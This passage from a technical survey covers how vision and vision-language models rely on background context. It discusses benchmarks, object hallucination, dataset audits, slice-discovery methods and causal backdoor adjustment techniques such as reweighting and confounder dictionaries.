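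Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard groups, by 9 to 24 points, compared with 8 to 20 points for ImageNet models. With the same network design, ViT-B/16, the drop was 10 points for the ImageNet model and 14 to 21 points for the CLIP models. Larger CLIP models had smaller drops, which fits the UrbanCars results for cars with only a misleading background. More training data did not reliably reduce the drop, although it was associated with better worst-group accuracy in Sarridis and colleagues' comparison.

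Wang and colleagues used one CLIP model's errors to select the animals and backgrounds in CounterAnimal. Some of the differences they selected will have been due to chance or specific to that model, and its drop of 30 points is the largest of any model they tested. Other CLIP models probably share some of its errors, so the selection favors ImageNet models over CLIP, while the older tests favored CLIP. CounterAnimal shows that CLIP has weaknesses of its own, but not which kind of model relies more on context overall. *From What to How*, which found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers, used different misleading cues, including 50 that researchers already knew from existing datasets.

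A second objection is that the hard pictures may be hard for reasons other than their backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* examined which parts of a picture CLIP had used. The method groups similar patches, hides one group at a time and measures how much the match between picture and label weakens. It counts an error as background-driven if the important patches lie mostly outside the animal. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore affected 2.0% of the easy pictures and 3.4% of the hard ones, which would explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

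This probably understates the role of the background. The count covers only errors, so it leaves out easy pictures that CLIP got right because of the background, such as the water ouzel it identified by the water. If water helps with many easy pictures and is missing from the hard ones, accuracy will drop even though CLIP never mistakes the background for another animal. The background could also determine which of two similar species CLIP picks, even when most of the important patches are on the animal.

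*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested the objection more directly with OCCAM, a method that isolates the object from its background before classification. Isolating the object hardly changed the gap between CounterAnimal's two groups for some CLIP models. The gap stayed at about 10 points for one model and 6 for another. Differences in pose, distance or visibility must explain much of the gap for those models.

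CLIP can still fail badly, though, when only the background changes. *Concept Regions Matter* used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, including beaches, kitchens and railway tracks. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. People who checked the edited pictures gave them 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the main object, so damage to the objects is unlikely to explain the whole drop. A swan in a kitchen is also much stranger than a polar bear on grass, so Bersch and colleagues' graded test would predict a larger effect.

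### Reporting objects that are not there

Models that answer questions in words may also report an object that is not in the picture, because it usually appears in such scenes. Researchers call this object hallucination.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* measured reliance on context with pictures that showed an object's usual context without the object. Before any correction, the tested model reported the absent object in 61% of pictures that showed only the background, 65% of those where software had filled in the gap, and 56% of natural pictures with a typical context.

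A model that often answers "yes" would score badly on this test whatever the context. The paper's results on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is in a picture, provide a rough check. Half the questions in the version used are about absent objects picked at random. The published scores imply that the three models studied, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, wrongly answered "yes" to 19 to 23% of these questions. The two tests use different pictures, but a typical context seems to make false reports about three times as common.

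Newer models were not consistently better. When the models described pictures freely, 24% of the objects LLaVA-1.6 mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 19% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 21% for the more recent Qwen3.5-9B. Not all of these errors come from context, since a model can also misread a shape.

Qu and Xie found a related pattern in LLaVA. When the correct answer was "yes", the model gave that answer more often if the words in the question had a high PMI. They interpret this as a bias towards "yes" for familiar combinations, regardless of the picture. But a model that recognises familiar combinations better would show the same pattern, and only questions whose correct answer is "no" could separate the two explanations.

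Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious correlations in a wider range of tasks. They started with 11,225 questions about pictures that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o picked out errors that might come from a misleading cue, and people checked them. In one case, the model had answered that a person walking with ski poles was skiing. For each error that passed, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, and kept the case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cases, about 1% of the original errors. The true share could well be higher, because GPT-4o did the first screening and may have missed errors caused by its own shortcuts.

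All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below chance (40.7%) on the 124 original pictures, and the best scored 37.9%. These scores understate the models' ability, because the test included only questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong, and other models tend to make similar mistakes. The generated images with the misleading cue are a fairer test, particularly for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were not used to choose the cases. They scored 50.0% and 51.5% on these images, compared with 85.5% and 82.0% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may do better.

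## Finding context features that nobody has listed

Waterbirds and CelebA include a context label for every picture, but most datasets do not. Methods that correct a model's reliance on context usually need someone to name the context feature, or at least guess it.

| What they examine | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Images with object names, boxes or places | Unusual counts, sizes and positions | Misses whatever nobody annotated |
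| Altered images | Images in two classes | How well the remaining information separates the classes | A model for another task may not use it |
| A model's errors | A trained model and labelled images | Clusters of errors, sometimes with a description | Descriptions are often wrong |
| A model's top-ranked images | A model, a query and unlabelled images | Words that fit the top images unusually often | Depends on machine-written captions |
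| Several environments | Labels for object and context in each one | Evidence of a hidden common cause | Selection can look the same |

### Auditing the dataset

The simplest audit counts what people have already annotated. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that takes images with their existing annotations and uses a separate network to label the type of scene. It calculates how often objects appear together, how much of the picture each one fills and how many kinds of scene it appears in. In COCO, people appeared in 56% of the pictures with hot dogs but only 15% of those with broccoli. Baseball gloves hardly ever appeared away from a baseball field. When the tool sorted all the objects in COCO into five equal groups by size, 77% of the aeroplanes fell into the largest group, because few pictures showed planes in the sky.

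Position can reveal a difference that counts miss. The tool estimates how far a person is from an object with

distance between their centres / √(area of person × area of object).

Dividing the gap by size accounts for perspective, since small figures are usually far from the camera, where a small gap in the picture is a large one in reality. Men and women appeared with church organs about equally often in OpenImages, but the men were closer to the organs and were usually playing them.

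The tool also compares places. For about 47% of the countries in YFCC100M, it estimated that visitors had taken most of the pictures. For some patterns it suggests a remedy, such as searching for aeroplanes together with mountains or desert to find images where the aeroplane appears smaller. The user has to decide which patterns matter, and there can be many. COCO's 80 types of object make 3,160 pairs, so a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 158 of them even if no two types were related.

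Annotations can also create a pattern. When people in OpenImages were too small for anyone to tell their gender, annotators still chose "male" 69% of the time, especially on sports fields and in parks. An audit of these labels would then show a link between men and sports fields that comes partly from the annotators' guesses.

A classifier can detect cues that nobody annotated. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict whether annotators had described the person in a picture as male or female. They then removed parts of the pictures and trained again, much as Zeng and colleagues did to find what distinguishes datasets. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random picture from one class above a random picture from the other.

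| What the classifier received (COCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Which of the 80 object types are present | 75.4% |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| Picture with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| Which of 10 random object types are present | 58.0% |
| Average colour of the picture | 58.0% |
| Chance | 50.0% |

The average colour of an image is three numbers, for red, green and blue. It probably helps predict gender because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appeared close up. In OpenImages it gave an AUC of 59.1%. These results show that the images contain a cue to gender, but a model trained to recognise bicycles may never use it, and Meister and colleagues make no causal claims.

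Audits can produce conflicting results even for simple measurements. Wang and colleagues report that in COCO, men fill 27% of the picture on average and women 14%, while Meister and colleagues report 13% for men and 18% for women. Both teams took gender from the captions, so they may have measured different sets of people, or one team may have swapped the labels. Meister and colleagues' result has some further support, because a classifier given only people's poses associated larger poses with women.

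### Clustering a model's errors

Slice discovery starts from a trained model's errors. A slice is a set of pictures that share some characteristic, such as cows on sand, and the aim is to find slices on which the model does badly. (Some training methods also use a model's mistakes to guess the groups, without describing them.)

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, start with labelled pictures that the model did not train on, along with its predictions. CLIP turns each picture into an embedding. A clustering algorithm then groups pictures with similar embeddings, labels and predictions. For a picture with embedding z, label y and prediction ŷ, it scores membership of slice j as

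P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)ᵞ × P(ŷ | j)ᵞ,

where a larger γ gives more weight to the type of error and less to how alike the pictures look. To describe a slice, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class and finds the phrase that best matches the remainder. If the slice contains cows on sand that the model called camels, subtracting the average cow should leave something close to "beach".

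Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they already knew of a weak slice, including medical images and recordings of brain activity. It found 36% of the slices, 12 points more than earlier methods. In some of the cases with photographs, they had built in a correlation between the label and another feature, and the phrase Domino ranked first described the slice correctly in 41% of these. But a much simpler method, which grouped pictures by label and prediction, was better at finding such slices. For example, it would put all the cows mistaken for camels in one slice, and if the model relies heavily on the ground, most of those cows will be on sand. The simple method does not identify what the pictures have in common.

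An embedding of a whole picture may barely register a small object. Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RaVL*, therefore divide pictures into regions and cluster the regions. They keep a cluster if, in at least a quarter of the relevant errors for some label, the region that best matches the wrong answer belongs to it. They then compare accuracy on pictures with and without the feature:

gap = w × (accuracy with − accuracy without), where w = 2 × min(n₁, n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

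and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pictures with and without it. Suppose a model recognises 95% of 80 cows on grass and 45% of 20 cows elsewhere. Then w is 0.4 and the gap is 0.2. The weight stops a handful of odd pictures from topping the list. RaVL adds up the sizes of the gaps for all labels and ranks the clusters by the total.

To test RaVL, Varma and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on data that linked a feature to a label, and kept the 654 models that learned the link. On average, 61.8% of RaVL's top ten regions showed the planted feature, compared with 21.2% for a random order and 17.1% for a version of Domino adapted to regions. RaVL's figure was 91.1% for the models with the strongest links, but only 46.0% for one CLIP model trained further on real photographs. They gave every method the correct boxes around the objects, which a new dataset would probably lack.

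### False alarms

Scores like these check only whether the top ten pictures in the best-matching slice fit the planted one. A method could report twenty slices, nineteen of them meaningless, and still get a perfect score. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that measuring how much of a planted slice a method recovers is also difficult, because methods may split one slice or merge several.

The top ten pictures in a slice can look very different from the rest. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared five methods on an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds. Domino scored best on the top ten, with 53% of the pictures in the right group, but across its whole matching slices the figure was only 5%. Their own method scored 78 to 83% on the top ten and 70 to 76% on whole slices. It needs a special network that first predicts a list of annotated concepts, such as the bird's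 size and the background, and then predicts the label from those, so it cannot find a feature missing from the list.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, measured false discoveries directly. They generated pictures of simple shapes and mislabelled certain groups in training, so they knew every group on which the model would fail. They counted a reported slice as a false discovery if it matched none of these groups. They also planted errors in COCO photographs.

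| Method | Groups found, generated pictures | False discoveries, generated pictures | Groups found, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The methods found far fewer groups in photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues accepted looser matches there. The researchers could not calculate false discoveries for the photographs, because a slice that matched no planted group might still reflect a real weakness.

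People can check such slices one at a time, but their descriptions of where the model fails are often wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed slices of COCO photographs to 15 computer science students, who described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected other pictures that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. Of the descriptions based on Domino's slices, 73% were correct, compared with 49% of those based on PlaneSpot's slices and 35% of those based on random errors.

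Descriptions that fitted more of the pictures in a slice were no more likely to be correct. In Plumb and colleagues' example of how this can happen, a model recognises 90% of zebras with people, but an algorithm that collects only the other 10% suggests that the model recognises none. Testing the model on all the pictures that fit the description avoids this error, and *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool for finding them. The students also disagreed about what the slices showed, and all three who saw the same slice gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices.

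### Searching without labels or a task

Slice discovery needs correct answers to identify errors, but a search for "expensive" televisions has none. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, examine which pictures a model ranks highest for a query. One model captions every picture, and another extracts objects and descriptions from the captions. After merging synonyms, SPELUNKA calculates for each term

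Δ = share of top-ranked pictures with the term − share of all pictures with the term.

It reports terms for which repeated resampling of the pictures gives a difference clearly above or below zero. For example, on a set of portraits, one model favoured smiling faces for the query "good".

The captions need not be accurate. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share α of the pictures that contain it and a share β of those that don't, the expected result is

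Δ observed = (α − β) × Δ true,

so the direction is right whenever α is greater than β. This assumes that α and β are the same for the top-ranked pictures as for the rest. Suppose half the pictures in both sets show grass, but the captioner mentions it in 80% of the top-ranked pictures that have it and 60% of such pictures overall. SPELUNKA would then report a 10-point excess of grass that does not exist.

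Parent and colleagues planted one bias by turning a random half of a set of television pictures grey. None of the 20 pictures that CLIP ranked highest for "expensive" were grey, and SPELUNKA listed "black-and-white" as the strongest association. In a test on Waterbirds, SPELUNKA extracted words such as "water" and "trees", which shows only that the captions mentioned the backgrounds. In the main comparison with other methods, SPELUNKA's terms predicted which pictures a model would rank in its top 5% with an average AUC of 0.93. That measures how well the terms describe the model's rankings, not whether the rankings are mistaken. Of 15 associations found in one set of faces, 14 had the same direction in another, which suggests that most were not due to chance, but the paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate.

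### From a candidate to a spurious correlation

Parent and colleagues chose at random which pictures would be grey, so greyness could not be related to how expensive the televisions already looked. An ordinary candidate feature may be related to other differences between the pictures. RaVL found that CLIP was 48.2 points more accurate on fast-food restaurants when the picture showed a shop sign. Pictures without a sign may be harder for other reasons, perhaps because they show the inside of the restaurant. Painting over the sign in the same picture would test whether CLIP uses it, just as background swaps and pasted objects test whether a model uses scenery.

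Even then, the sign might be a good clue, as context often is. Knowing how the pictures came about can also help judge a candidate. RaVL also found that a medical model detected enlarged hearts more accurately when metal clips on the patient's clothing were visible. The hospital's routine might explain the link, for example if the sickest patients stayed dressed.

Comparing counts from several environments can sometimes reveal a hidden common cause. A single source is not enough, because confounding and selection can produce the same odds ratio. Suppose someone has labelled the animal and the ground in pictures from many regions, and wants to know whether something unrecorded influences both. For each region, they calculate the share of animals that are on grass and the share of those that are cows.

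If only the ground determines which animal people keep, the share of cows on grass may differ between regions, but it should not rise with the amount of grass. Suppose instead that climate determines both. In wet places, 90% of the ground is grass and 90% of the animals are cows; in dry places, both figures are 10%. In a region that is 80% wet, 74% of the animals stand on grass, and 88% of those are cows. In a region that is 20% wet, the figures are 26% and 65%. Formally, the test asks whether

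Zⱼ ⊥ Yᵢ | Zᵢ

for two pictures i and j from the same region, where Y is the animal and Z the ground. Under a hidden common cause this independence fails, because the ground in one picture gives information about the climate in which the other was taken.

The test has demanding assumptions. The amount of grass in a region must be unrelated to how its farmers choose animals for a given type of ground, and the hidden cause must vary between regions for the test to detect it. Each region supplies only one pair of shares, so a million pictures from two regions are still very little evidence. The direction of any direct effect also matters. If farmers buy cows and then sow pasture for them, regions with more cows will have more grass and a higher share of cows on it, even without a common cause.

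Selection can also make the test give a false positive. Suppose every region has equal numbers of cows and camels on grass and on sand. In one region, people post 90% of the cows on grass and 30% of everything else. In another, they post 30% of everything. In the first region, 67% of the posted animals are on grass, and 75% of those are cows. In the second, both figures are 50%. If posting habits vary like this across many regions, the test will indicate a hidden common cause, although the only cause is what people chose to post.

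## Backdoor adjustment

Suppose an engineer has confirmed that a classifier relies on the ground to tell cows from camels, and wants to stop it. Photographing each animal on randomly chosen ground would break the link between animal and ground, but the training pictures have already been taken. Backdoor adjustment uses the existing pictures to estimate what that experiment would have shown. The analyst groups the pictures by type of ground, examines each animal within each group, and then averages the results across the groups, giving each type of ground the same weight for every animal.

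A backdoor path is a path between a cause and its effect that begins with an arrow into the cause. With the animal Y as the cause and the image X as the effect, the path is

animal ← climate → ground → image

Little and Badawy (2020), in *Causal bootstrapping*, set out the backdoor criterion, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for choosing what to adjust for. A set of variables Z is suitable if

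- no variable in Z is a direct or indirect effect of Y, and
- Z blocks every backdoor path between Y and X.

The ground meets both conditions, so nobody needs to have recorded the climate. If farmers bought cows and then sowed pasture, however, the ground would be an effect of the animal, and adjusting for it would remove part of the cow's real influence on the picture. When the criterion holds,

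p(x | do(y)) = Σ p(x | y, z) × p(z),

where the sum runs over the values of Z. The corresponding formula for the unadjusted data is

p(x | y) = Σ p(x | y, z) × p(z | y).

Only the last factor differs. In the cow dataset, grass is the background in 97.3% of cow pictures but 50% of all pictures. Adjustment replaces 97.3% with 50% and does not change how cows look on either background.

### Setting the label or setting the image

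Researchers use "backdoor adjustment" for two different interventions. For one of them, p(x | do(y)) describes the pictures that would result if someone placed animals without regard to the ground. An engineer can simulate such pictures, train an ordinary classifier on them and use it as usual.

Many computer vision papers instead aim for

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | x, z) × P(z),

the probability of each label when someone sets the image. This is useful for classification only if the image influences the label, as when an annotator supplies it.

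The two formulas also require different things of the data. Adjustment needs positivity, meaning that every combination in the formula must occur with non-zero probability. Estimating p(x | do(y)) requires each animal to appear on each kind of ground. Estimating P(Y | do(X)) requires each image to be possible in each context, but a photograph plainly showing grass was not taken on sand, so no data can supply the probability of "cow" given that photograph and sandy ground. Methods that aim to estimate P(Y | do(X)) must therefore separate the object from its context or extrapolate.

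### Weighting pictures by their recorded context

If someone has recorded the context, a little algebra turns the formula for p(x | do(y)) into a set of weights. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(x | y, z) = p(x, y, z) / [p(y | z) × p(z)].

Substituting this into the backdoor formula cancels p(z):

p(x | do(y)) = Σ p(x, y, z) / p(y | z).

Each picture with label y and context z therefore counts 1/p(y | z) times.

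| Group | Images | Animal's share of pictures on that ground | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 720 | 720/740 | 1.03 | 740 |
| Cow on sand | 20 | 20/740 | 37 | 740 |
| Camel on grass | 20 | 20/740 | 37 | 740 |
| Camel on sand | 720 | 720/740 | 1.03 | 740 |

The weighted totals sum to 2,960, twice the size of the dataset, because the weights simulate one experiment in which every animal is a cow and another in which every animal is a camel. The odds of cow to camel are now 1 to 1 whatever the ground. If shape identifies the animal correctly 95% of the time, the best classifier for the weighted data gives a cow-shaped animal on sand a 95% probability of being a cow, up from 35% before weighting.

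The four totals are equal only because the dataset has as many grass pictures as sand pictures. In general, the weights give every animal the dataset's overall mix of contexts. If grass appeared in 900 of 1,200 pictures and sand in the other 300, the weighted totals for both cows and camels would be 900 on grass and 300 on sand.

The same weights also correct for selection based on the animal and the ground, but not for selection based on the image, which can change the mix of pictures within each group.

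Weights also cannot make up for a missing group, such as cows on sand, because there would be no pictures to weight. If the dataset had only one picture of a cow on sand, that picture would get a weight of 721. Even with 20 such pictures, the standard formula for effective sample size implies that the 740 weighted cow pictures carry about as much information as 78 equally weighted ones.

Little and Badawy use the weights to build a new dataset, a procedure they call causal bootstrapping. For each label, they sample pictures with that label from the original data, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. Any learning algorithm can then train on the new dataset without modification.

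They tested the procedure with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on pictures of handwritten 2s and 6s whose brightness they had correlated with the digit. They also tried it on voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease. The recordings came from three experiments in different countries, and the proportion of patients varied between experiments. Guessing would score 50% on either task.

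| Task | Training data | Test data with the confounding | Test data without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Original | 96% | 58% |
| Digits | Resampled | 97% | 93% |
| Parkinson's disease | Original | 90% | 57% |
| Parkinson's disease | Resampled | 73% | 69% |

On the digits, resampling removed nearly all of the harm without lowering performance. This case was favourable because the researchers had created the confounding themselves and could measure brightness exactly. On the voice recordings, resampling gained 12 points on unconfounded data but lost 17 on confounded data. Much of the original 90% must have come from recognising which experiment a recording belonged to.

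Little and Badawy list several limits. The analyst has to know the relevant part of the causal graph. The probability p(y | z) is hard to estimate when Z contains many variables. For example, ten yes-or-no context features make 1,024 possible contexts, so the 1,480 cow and camel pictures would average fewer than two per context. Resampling creates copies, and accuracy will look too high if copies of one picture end up in both the training and test sets. Large networks can also memorize the copies, which weakens the effect of the weights.

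### A dictionary in place of recorded context

Many researchers have tried to build the adjustment into the network when nobody has recorded the context. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a design that later papers have adapted. Its network, VC R-CNN, receives the features of one region of a photograph, such as a toilet, and learns to predict the label of another object in it, such as a person. X is the region, Y is the other object's label, and Z stands for the things that tend to surround them. Other models then use the learned features to write captions or answer questions.

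They began with a calculation from the object labels in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The calculation gave a higher value for P(person | do(toilet)) than for P(person | toilet). To see how this can happen, suppose that people appear in 20% of toilet pictures with a sink and 60% of those without one. Suppose also that sinks appear in 80% of toilet pictures but only 10% of all pictures. Then

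- P(person | toilet) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 28%
- P(person | do(toilet)) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 56%

This calculation does apply the backdoor formula, because COCO's labels record which objects each picture contains. Wang and colleagues treat these objects as visible signs of hidden confounders, not as causes of one another, so a toaster and a refrigerator stand for "kitchen".

The network itself approximates the formula in four steps:

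1. For each of COCO's 80 object types, average the features of all its regions. These 80 averages form a "confounder dictionary", which stays fixed during training.
2. Write the adjusted prediction as the average of softmax(f(x, z)) over the dictionary entries z. The function f gives each label a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.
3. To save computation, average the scores first and apply softmax once.
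4. Make the scores linear, so that the average is W₁x + W₂ × E[g(z)], where W₁ and W₂ are learned weights and E[g(z)] is an average over the dictionary.

Averaging the log-odds and then converting to a probability gives a different result from averaging the probabilities. In the unweighted cow dataset, a cow-shaped animal has log-odds for "cow" of 6.53 on grass and −0.64 on sand, or probabilities of 99.9% and 35%. With equal weight on the two grounds, the average probability is 67%, but the average log-odds is 2.94, which corresponds to a probability of 95%.

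To calculate E[g(z)], the network compares every dictionary entry with the features of region y, the object whose label it is predicting. It gives more weight to the entries that match best, a mechanism called attention, and also accounts for how common each object type is.

These equations do not carry out the adjustment they start from. The region x enters only through W₁x, while the confounder term depends on y and the fixed dictionary. Context therefore cannot change what x implies about the label, although the sink did so in the toilet example. More importantly, the backdoor formula requires P(Y | x, z) for contexts that occurred, such as how often a person appears near a toilet with and without a sink present. The training objective does not condition on which other objects surrounded a particular toilet, so the weights W₁ are fitted to the same lopsided pairings as in ordinary training.

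The problem is clearest without attention, when the dictionary average is the same for every picture. The confounder term is then a constant, and the model reduces to an ordinary softmax classifier that estimates P(Y | X).

The paper's experiments fit this reading. Wang and colleagues trained a control set of features to predict the surrounding objects without a dictionary. They added each set of features to a captioning model, which they scored by agreement with human captions, and to a question-answering model.

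| Added features | Caption score | Question accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control without a dictionary | 128.6 | 67.4% |
| Dictionary, plain average | 128.9 | 67.2% |
| Random dictionary | 127.5 | 66.9% |
| Dictionary with attention (full method) | 131.6 | 67.7% |

The plain average did about as well as the control, as one would expect if it adds only a constant. The improvement came with attention, which uses the appearance of the object the network has to identify. Random vectors did poorly, which indicates that the contents of the dictionary matter, but they may matter as descriptions of object types rather than as confounders.

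Using the features in another captioning model reduced the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture from 8.1% to 6.5%. The control features alone reduced it to 7.1%, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on the dictionary.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dictionary can only approximate the real confounders, and that some entries may be colliders, in which case adjusting for them would create bias. They used a separate model to remove suspicious training examples, but this barely changed the results. They also show cases where attention selected implausible confounders, such as a giraffe for a dog and a vase. When they tried building the dictionary from the contexts within each image, which would have been closer to the formula, training became unstable.

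### Dictionaries in multimodal models

*Causal-LLaVA* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to LLaVA, which passes CLIP's output to a language model. Hu and colleagues looked at the average features of dining tables and of the ten objects that most often appear with them. These features were not noticeably close together in CLIP's output, but they were tightly clustered after the projector, which converts that output into a form the language model can use. Hu and colleagues argue that this clustering leads LLaVA to report chairs around a table that has none.

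Causal-LLaVA adds dictionary averages to the projector and to the last layer of the language model, with weights that depend on the input. According to the paper's appendix, this dependence keeps each average from collapsing to a static vector. But it also brings back the problem that adjustment is meant to solve. The weights act like P(z | x), the factor that backdoor adjustment replaces with P(z), so the average is no longer an adjustment. If pictures of tables give most weight to the "chair" entry, for example, the model is again using the fact that chairs usually accompany tables. Fixed weights would avoid this, but in a model that simply adds a dictionary term, the average would then do no more than an ordinary constant.

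The reported gains are mostly small. In the smallest version of LLaVA, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 9.5% to 9.2%, and the share of captions with at least one absent object fell from 33.0% to 30.9%. In LLaVA-1.5, these shares fell from 14.9% to 14.8% and from 52.1% to 51.4%. The paper highlights a 22.6% increase in a perception score, from 711 to 872, for one 13-billion-parameter model, but the same score rose by less than 1% for LLaVA-1.5.

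Hu and colleagues tried the added modules in different places and found that using them in both worked best. They did not test a random dictionary or an ordinary module of the same size, so extra capacity could explain the gains. For some versions they also doubled the batch size and halved the learning rate in the first stage of training, so the modules were not the only change.

Zou, Jia and Bao (2025), in *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, built a dictionary from 1,000 correct answers to questions about film scenes, with weights that depend on the input. They combined it with an extra training loss based on mismatched pictures and tested each part on 1,045 questions chosen to make common shortcuts less useful. Accuracy was 37.7% for the original model, 41.2% with the dictionary alone, 41.9% with the loss alone and 42.2% with both. Adding the dictionary to the loss therefore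 gave about three more correct answers. Adding it helped more when the model also had to choose the right reason for its answer, raising accuracy from 16.0% to 18.4%. On the original test, which still contained the shortcuts, the full method lowered this combined accuracy from 53.3% to 52.2%.

### Splitting the data by inferred context

Another way to approximate the adjustment is to split the training pictures by context and train a model whose predictions are accurate in every split. If every picture in a split shows grass, the grass cannot help the model distinguish the animals in that split. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes two difficulties with this approach.

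One requirement of backdoor adjustment is positivity, but some pairings of class and context hardly exist, such as a fish in the sky, so a split for each context would lack some classes. When the researchers gave each context its own split, the accuracy of existing methods dropped sharply.

Merging contexts into larger splits leads to the other difficulty, over-adjustment. In one of the paper's examples, every bird photographed in the sky has its wings spread. The split with the sky pictures then differs from the others in wing position as well as background. A model trained to ignore whatever varies between splits may discard the wings, although they are a good sign of a bird.

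Their method, CaaM, needs no context labels. It divides an image's features into two complementary parts: where attention gives a feature a weight of a for one part, it gives a weight of 1 − a for the other. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Train one classifier on the part meant for the object, with a penalty if its behaviour differs between the current splits. Train another on the part meant for the context, without the penalty.
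2. Sort the pictures into new splits so that the context classifier behaves as inconsistently between them as possible.

Over many rounds, this divides the data in several ways, and these divisions should overlap less with useful features such as wings than one coarse division would.

Wang and colleagues tested CaaM on animal pictures from NICO, a dataset that labels both object and context. Each animal appeared in ten contexts, three of which were only in the test pictures.

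| Model | Test accuracy on NICO |
|---|---|
| Standard network | 42.6% |
| The same network with ordinary attention | 42.5% |
| Three earlier methods with human-labelled splits | 41.2 to 43.0% |
| CaaM with random splits | 43.4% |
| CaaM with human-labelled splits | 45.8% |
| CaaM with its own splits | 46.6% |

The version with random splits has the same architecture as the full method, so it helps separate the effect of the splits from that of added capacity. It gained only 0.9 points over ordinary attention, while the full method gained 4.2. Most of the improvement therefore depended on how CaaM chose its splits. On another dataset, the share of attention falling inside a box around the object also rose, from 69.7% to 78.4%.

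These results support CaaM as a training method, but they do not show that it estimates P(Y | do(X)). Without context labels, CaaM can identify context features only by whether their link with the label varies between splits, and the link between a bird's visible wings and its label can vary too. The backdoor formula also cannot adjust for the three contexts missing from each animal's training pictures, so any gain in those contexts comes from the network extrapolating.

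### Borrowing context from other images

Mao and colleagues are more explicit about what they have to assume. Because different causal models can fit the same images and labels but imply different values of P(Y | do(X)), they add three assumptions:

- Decomposition: an image consists of causal factors, such as a bird's shape, and spurious factors, such as patches of blue. The annotator's hidden concept is linked to the causal factors only through the spurious ones.
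- Sufficient representation: a network can turn the image into a representation r that keeps all the information about the causal factors.
- Selective prediction: when a second network receives r from one image together with another image x′, it takes the causal factors from r and the spurious factors from x′.

If all three hold, the spurious factors block every backdoor path between the causal factors and the label, and

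P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(r | x) Σ P(y | r, x′) × P(x′),

where the outer sum runs over representations and the inner sum over images x′. The prediction thus combines the object in one picture with the contexts of many others. For a cow-shaped animal in the unweighted cow dataset, this gives the 67% probability of "cow" found by averaging over the two grounds, whichever ground the animal actually stood on.

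To encourage selective prediction, Mao and colleagues give the second network x′ only as small patches, which preserve colour and texture but lose the overall shape. During training, x′ is another picture from the same class, so its patches already supply the easy cues and the network needs r mainly for the rest. At test time, the program draws 256 training pictures from all classes as x′ and averages the predictions, which should cancel the influence of the pictures' contexts.

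The ablation used the same trained network with a single pass instead of the average. The Waterbirds figures are for the worst group. The digits had ten classes, and their background colours changed between training and test.

| Test | Ordinary training | Same network, single pass | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 52.0% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| Coloured digits, new colour pairings | 8.3% | 38.8% | 51.4% |
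| Coloured digits, familiar pairings | 99.5% | 97.4% | 82.9% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes, one representation | 17.3% | 14.1% | 19.1% |

On Waterbirds, the architecture and its training account for 19.6 of the 25.9 points gained, and averaging for the other 6.3. On the sketches, the new network did worse than ordinary training until its predictions were averaged. Averaging therefore helps in its own right, though part of its benefit may come from cancelling random errors, as averaging usually does. It can also reduce accuracy when context is informative, as it did by 14.5 points on digits with familiar colour pairings.

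The adjustment depends mainly on the assumption of selective prediction, and labelled images are not enough to confirm it. If the patches miss some feature of the background, such as the outline of a shore, the network can still take that feature from r. Most combinations of r and x′ at test time are also unlike those in training, where both always came from the same class.

Mao and colleagues point out that their formula resembles front-door adjustment, a method for cases where nobody has recorded the confounder. It requires a mediator M that carries the whole effect of Y on X and has no unblocked confounding of its own with either of them. Then

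p(x | do(y)) = Σ p(m | y) Σ p(x | y′, m) × p(y′),

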